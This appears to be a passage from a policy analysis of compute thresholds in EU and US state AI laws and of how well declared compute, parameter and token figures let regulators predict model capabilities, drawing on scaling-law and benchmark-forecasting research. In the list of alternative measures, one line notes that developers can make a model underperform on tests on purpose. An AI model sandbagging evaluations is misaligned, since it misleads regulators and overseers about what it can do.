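Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10^25 FLOP is much less certain. Their estimates for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing. The Commission could count more accurately from the notices it receives, but these would omit models on the market before August 2025 that providers did not yet have to report.

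### Proposals to move or replace the threshold

More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but as more models exceed it, raising it would help regulators examine each covered model properly.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. At their growth rate of four to five times a year, this tenfold increase would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, so the new threshold would soon need another increase.

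France and Germany also want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, was among the experts who supported a revision. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 but had not committed to an update by April 2026.

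#### A moving threshold

A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest training run. For example, a regulator could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, and recalculate the threshold every three months. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the number that Erben and colleagues consider manageable.

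The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which the EU's notices should supply but California's reports do not. A regulator relying on public information alone would have two rough estimates for GPT-6 Astra, 6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 6 × 10^25 or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A moving threshold would also make planning harder, because one company's very large training run could change another company's duties. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

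#### Other measures

Regulators could replace compute with another measure or add a second one:

- **Training cost** is easy to understand, but the law would have to specify whether it includes salaries and failed experiments. Computing power also becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so after three years the same budget would buy about 2.5 times as much compute.
- **Effective compute** takes better algorithms into account. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now because there is no standard way to measure it.
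- **Benchmark scores** measure abilities directly but are available only once training is under way. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, and a poor score does not prove that the model lacks an ability.
- **Reach**, the number of people using a model, is the subject of another Joint Research Centre study, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. It could identify a small but very widely used model, though only after release.

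None of these can fully replace compute as an early trigger, because cost depends on changing prices and the other three can only be measured once a model exists. Benchmark scores and reach would be more useful as a second way to bring models under a law. In California and New York, they could cover some of the capable or widely used models that the compute threshold misses.

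## Whether the fields would let a regulator predict capabilities

To predict what a model can do, a regulator has to turn the declared figures into an expected test score. A hypothetical model illustrates what information each recipient would start with.

### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion total and 200 billion active parameters. Pre-training uses 60 trillion tokens, each once, and takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training takes another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of the 1.2 × 10^26 total. The developer is a large company that has signed the EU Code. For simplicity, assume that it used no synthetic data from other models and that all the post-training compute counts under any rule that includes post-training.

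| Recipient | Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2023 order and draft rule | Above 10^26, if the two stages count as one run | Nothing | Nothing | Red-team results |
| EU AI Office | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^12 total | 6.0 × 10^13 | Full results in the Model Report |
| EU national authorities | 10^26 | Over 1 trillion total | 6 × 10^13 | Nothing |
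| EU downstream providers | Nothing | Over 1 trillion total | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public, EU summary | Nothing | Nothing | Over 10 trillion | Nothing |
| Public, California | Nothing | Nothing | A range, in a unit the developer chooses | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Public, New York | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Public, Illinois (from summaries of the law) | None described | None described | None described | Summaries of risk assessments |

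The laws of the three US states clearly or probably cover the model, but they don't give anyone outside the company a number that could be used in a scaling law. Only the two kinds of EU authority have such numbers.

#### Recovering the active parameters

An official at the AI Office who put the declared total parameters and tokens into the 6PD formula would get 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the declared compute. The developer would appear to have hidden most of its training compute, although every entry is correct.

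A regulator can estimate the model's active parameter count from the inference field in the *Model Documentation Form*, which lists 4 × 10^16 FLOP for generating 100,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so dividing the listed figure by 200,000 gives about 2 × 10^11 active parameters. With that count, the 6PD formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for one pass over the data, which leaves 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the declared total unexplained.

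Post-training is the obvious explanation for these entries, but a developer could also have produced them with almost no post-training, by repeating its data until the model had processed 100 trillion tokens. To find out which happened, the official would have to look in the free-text description of training or ask the developer.

National authorities can do the same calculation, because they receive the inference figure to two significant figures. They would know this model's active parameters far more precisely than its total parameters, which they receive only as "over 1 trillion". The active parameters and the rounded token count imply between 6.6 and 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP for one pass of pre-training. That range is much narrower than the order of magnitude they receive for total compute, so the coarse rounding conceals less than its drafters may have intended.

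This estimate of active parameters fails if the provider measures inference compute differently. Suppose the provider multiplies chip time by peak speed, but the chips reach only 10% of that peak when generating text. The entry would be 4 × 10^17 FLOP and would imply 2 trillion active parameters, the same as the declared total, so the model would look dense. Long inputs also add computation that the factor of 2 leaves out. The provider has to describe the task and hardware, and an official should read that description before making the estimate.

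### How much a wrong or rounded input matters

With the 2022 constants, the loss formula predicts about 1.81 for the active parameter count and 1.77 for the total. With the corrected constants, it predicts 1.89 and 1.86. In both cases the choice of count changes the prediction by about 0.03, which is slightly more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla predicted with the corrected constants. Neither count gives the right prediction for this model, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models, and a mixture-of-experts model probably performs somewhere between a dense model of its active size and one of its total size. The formula also doesn't account for the 40% of compute that went into post-training.

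Loss is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the errors into a scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

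The fit used no information about compute, so it can fairly be used to test how much of capability compute explains. Among models built with the same recipe, Ho and colleagues expect capability to follow C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents algorithm quality. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. They also estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That rate is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1 to 50, so the table also uses a slower rate of threefold a year.

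| Uncertainty about the invented model | Factor in compute | Years of progress at 3× a year | Years of progress at 6× a year | Capability points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two significant figures | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The Commission's 30% margin | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Total parameters used in place of active ones | 6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Order of magnitude only | 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.39 |

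The last row assumes that the provider reports only the power of ten, so that "10^26" covers everything from 10^26 to 10^27. An authority with only that entry would predict capabilities about as poorly as one that knows the exact compute but can't tell this year's training methods from those of one or two years ago. For the AI Office, rounding adds little uncertainty. The 30% margin adds several times more, but this is still equivalent to only four to seven months of progress.

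These conversions depend on k, which was 0.12 for one Llama generation and 0.20 for another. A tenfold difference in compute could therefore correspond to a difference of 0.28 to 0.46 points.

### Predicting a rough overall level

Scaling analyses work best inside one company, where the small models and the planned large one share a training recipe. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the goal of forecasting training statistics and benchmark results from smaller runs so that developers can budget. A regulator with one Form per model has no such series of runs to forecast from.

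A regulator would instead have to compare models from different developers. Owen tried this in 2024 by fitting S-shaped curves of benchmark performance against compute for public models from several families (sets of models of different sizes built from the same recipe). According to Ho and colleagues, one difficulty Owen found is that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve. A regulator worried about a new ability would usually be making forecasts at that early stage.

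Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how much mixing model families weakens predictions of capability from compute. They reduced the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families to a few components, each a weighted mix of the scores. The main component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation.

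In a harder test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves on 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to predict the scores of 30 larger ones on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For arithmetic tasks, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that. The benchmark components predicted scores on both kinds of task well. Compute was a much worse predictor, probably because the same amount of it produces more capability in some model families than in others.

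Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give error sizes that a regulator could plan with. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, fitted curves on the older models and predicted the newer ones:

| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Ratings from users who compared pairs of answers | 8.0 |
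| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

With a typical error of 10 points, a model forecast at 60% could easily score 50% or 70%. Even to reach this accuracy, Pimpale and colleagues had to adjust compute for models trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The AI Office could make this adjustment, but it requires separate parameter and token counts, so it can't be made from compute alone.

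The order changed when they made the full prediction, from input to score, for only the best models of each period. The best method using compute had an error of 10.5 points, and the best using release date had an error of 8.2. This comparison is noisy because few models are at the frontier at any one time, but it suggests that a release date may be as useful to a regulator as a confidential compute declaration for predicting a leading model's score. For their forecasts of software, cybersecurity and AI research tests, they used release dates because most leading developers no longer publish compute.

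#### Predicting a ceiling instead of a score

Compute looks more useful for estimating the best performance developers are likely to get from a model. This is also closer to what a safety regulator needs, because others may improve a model after its release. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 of their own to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

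They then checked the curves against newer models. If a ceiling still holds, 98% of the newer models should be below it. The actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute thus improved the predictions, though less than one might expect given how much the law relies on it. For four of the six benchmarks, the ceiling hardly moved between periods.

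Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hard problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Part of the rise may be because developers trained later models of that size on more data. Even so, a regulator who knew the exact parameter count but used the curve from the start of the data would have underestimated the later ceiling by about 90 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the ceiling for the same size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

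The method also needs the invented model's pre-training compute, 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Form records its total compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Zhang and colleagues tested the open-model curves only over the range of compute where older and newer models overlapped, so the tests provide little evidence about a model larger than those before it.

The AI Office could therefore realistically aim to predict a model's rough overall capability level, provided that it refits its curves at least once a year and accepts errors of around ten points. National authorities could attempt a cruder prediction. The American states could not, because they have no data to enter into the curves.

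### Ranking models

A regulator could easily rank models within a family by compute, since more compute nearly always means a better model. Compute is a less reliable guide across developers, or across generations from the same developer, because differences in method can affect capability more than differences in compute.

GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

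If both models had used the same compute, a gap of 0.56 points would be equivalent to a 28-fold increase in compute at the average k, and to between a 16-fold and a more than 100-fold increase across the three Llama generations. Sixfold yearly progress would account for only about a 2.4-fold increase in half a year. Part of the gap comes from inference, because GPT-5 ran at a setting that lets it reason at length before answering.

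Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training unusually productive, and let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one given $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI applied the methods to a smaller model because scaling them up to the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare.

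A regulator comparing the two completed Forms would thus have found less compute and probably fewer parameters listed for the better model. Epoch's figures are rough, and the tenfold saving varies by benchmark, but a regulator who predicted capabilities from these fields would have underestimated the better model, which is the error that matters most for safety.

The reversal may be temporary. Once post-training uses a large share of the compute budget, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole budget, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Outsiders can't check this properly because OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra.

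How models rank also depends on the skill being tested. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model whose official name is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). GPT-4.5 is slightly ahead of it on the general capability scale. You's view fits a pattern that Ho and colleagues measured, in which some Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

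A regulator can use declared compute to distinguish the hypothetical model from one trained with 10^24 FLOP, but should not use it to choose which of two models near 10^26 FLOP to examine more closely.

### Predicting a specific dangerous capability

Performance on single tasks is much less regular than average performance across tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks in an earlier study that had reported good predictions. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or was too noisy to tell.

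The results also depended on how the experiments were set up. When Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, performance on a test of everyday reasoning rose and fell as scale increased in one study but improved smoothly in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Much of this evidence comes from small models, and better measurement may remove some of the irregularity. But a regulator can't know in advance whether the ability it worries about is among the predictable 39%.

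A benchmark score is itself only a stand-in for uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds no single test that can serve as the main indicator of biological risk, although it uses a simulated network for attack tests as the main indicator of cyber risk. Models already help a great deal with information about biology and substantially with design. Their help with the complete chain of steps is low and uncertain, and it has not risen steadily from one generation to the next, so a curve that always rises with compute can't describe it.

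*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more promising route, which is to fit a statistical model to past experiments with human participants and use it to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. New human trials would be reserved for spot checks and for forecasts above a set limit. The predictors would differ by risk. For instance, biology exams and reliable instruction-following would be used to predict biological uplift, and coding and exploit-writing tests to predict cyber uplift. None of the proposed predictors is compute, parameters or tokens.

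Results also depend on the tools and inference compute the tester gives the model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on a software-repair benchmark from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public set-up with the same model reached 62%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting performance as a curve over inference compute, together with the test procedure. The EU's inference field can't replace such a curve because it records how much compute the invented model uses for 100,000 tokens, not how much better the model would plan a cyberattack if it could use ten million.

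The declared fields are close to useless on their own for predicting capabilities. A very small compute figure might justify testing a general-purpose model later than others, but measuring how large a biological or cyber risk is requires tests.

### The best case for prediction

A defender of the EU fields could object that the AI Office need not rely on a single Form. It can calibrate its curves on public data, ask providers for more detail, and use the providers' forecasts.

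Public calibration requires relatively little testing. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, and Zhang and colleagues needed only about a fifth of the full evaluation budget. The AI Office could run a common set of tests on one or two dozen open models whose parameter and token counts are known.

Those models mostly stop well short of the frontier. The largest model that Ruan and colleagues used for fitting took about 1/1,400 of the invented model's compute. Public compute figures for closed models are weak. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inferred from benchmark scores, so using it to learn how compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. The notices give the AI Office better compute data than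 anyone outside it has, which is probably the strongest argument for collecting them.

A regulator could use follow-up requests to obtain the active parameters, the split between stages and the number of passes over the data. These details would resolve the ambiguities in the invented model's Form. They would not show how much each unit of post-training had improved capabilities, which is the respect in which GPT-5 departed from the trend.

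Past test results would have given a better forecast in that case. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 score 2.28 and 2.51 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, both above GPT-4.5. A regulator who assumed that OpenAI's next flagship would at least match its best existing model would have forecast a score of at least 2.51 for GPT-5 without knowing its compute. GPT-5 scored 2.65.

Providers have the best data for forecasting a model's capabilities because they can draw on smaller training runs that used the same recipe. Under the current rules, though, benchmark forecasts come mainly from providers who contest their classification and benefit from predicting low scores. The forecasts in the Safety and Security Frameworks concern when models will reach risk tiers, and few will be easy to check for accuracy.

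The AI Office could make such forecasts more credible by checking them against later results. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in advance and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. A provider could likewise file expected scores on named tests with its notice, and the Office could compare them with the Model Report. After a few models, the Office would know which providers' forecasts to trust. Neither the guidelines nor the Code requires every provider to file expected scores.

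Even in the best case, most of the predictive power comes from test scores and from information that only the developer has. The declared figures help a regulator interpret both. A prediction is most useful in the months between the notice and the end of training.

### Which missing fields would help most

For the American laws, the obvious addition is the compute figure itself. The EU has that figure, and could improve its predictions most with the following fields, in descending order of value:

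1. **Scores on a common set of tests, with the conditions.** Other benchmarks predicted a model's score with two-thirds of the error that compute did in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues. The field should state the tools and the inference compute used, and give scores at several levels of inference compute. Scores from partly trained versions would make it useful before release.
2. **Compute by stage.** Pre-training, parameter updates in post-training, and the generation of answers and synthetic data should each have an entry. Ceiling curves need the pre-training figure, and a sudden growth in the other entries would warn the regulator that its old curve may no longer apply.
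3. **Parent models.** Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their compute analysis because the compute of the final run does not explain such a model's abilities. The Form asks how the provider generated its synthetic data, but has no entry for the parent's compute or for the number of tokens it supplied.
4. **Final pre-training loss on a shared text, with the data mix.** *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss tracks capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Between companies the data differs, so a loss figure without the mix could mislead. This field would be most useful for comparing successive models from one developer.
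5. **Active parameters and passes over the data.** Both are easy to report and would prevent the sixfold error in the invented model's compute check. They come last because an official can often work out the active count from the inference entry, and can ask about the passes.

More significant figures would help much less. Reporting the invented model's compute to three significant figures instead of two would remove most of an uncertainty of about 0.014 capability points. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 40 times that uncertainty.
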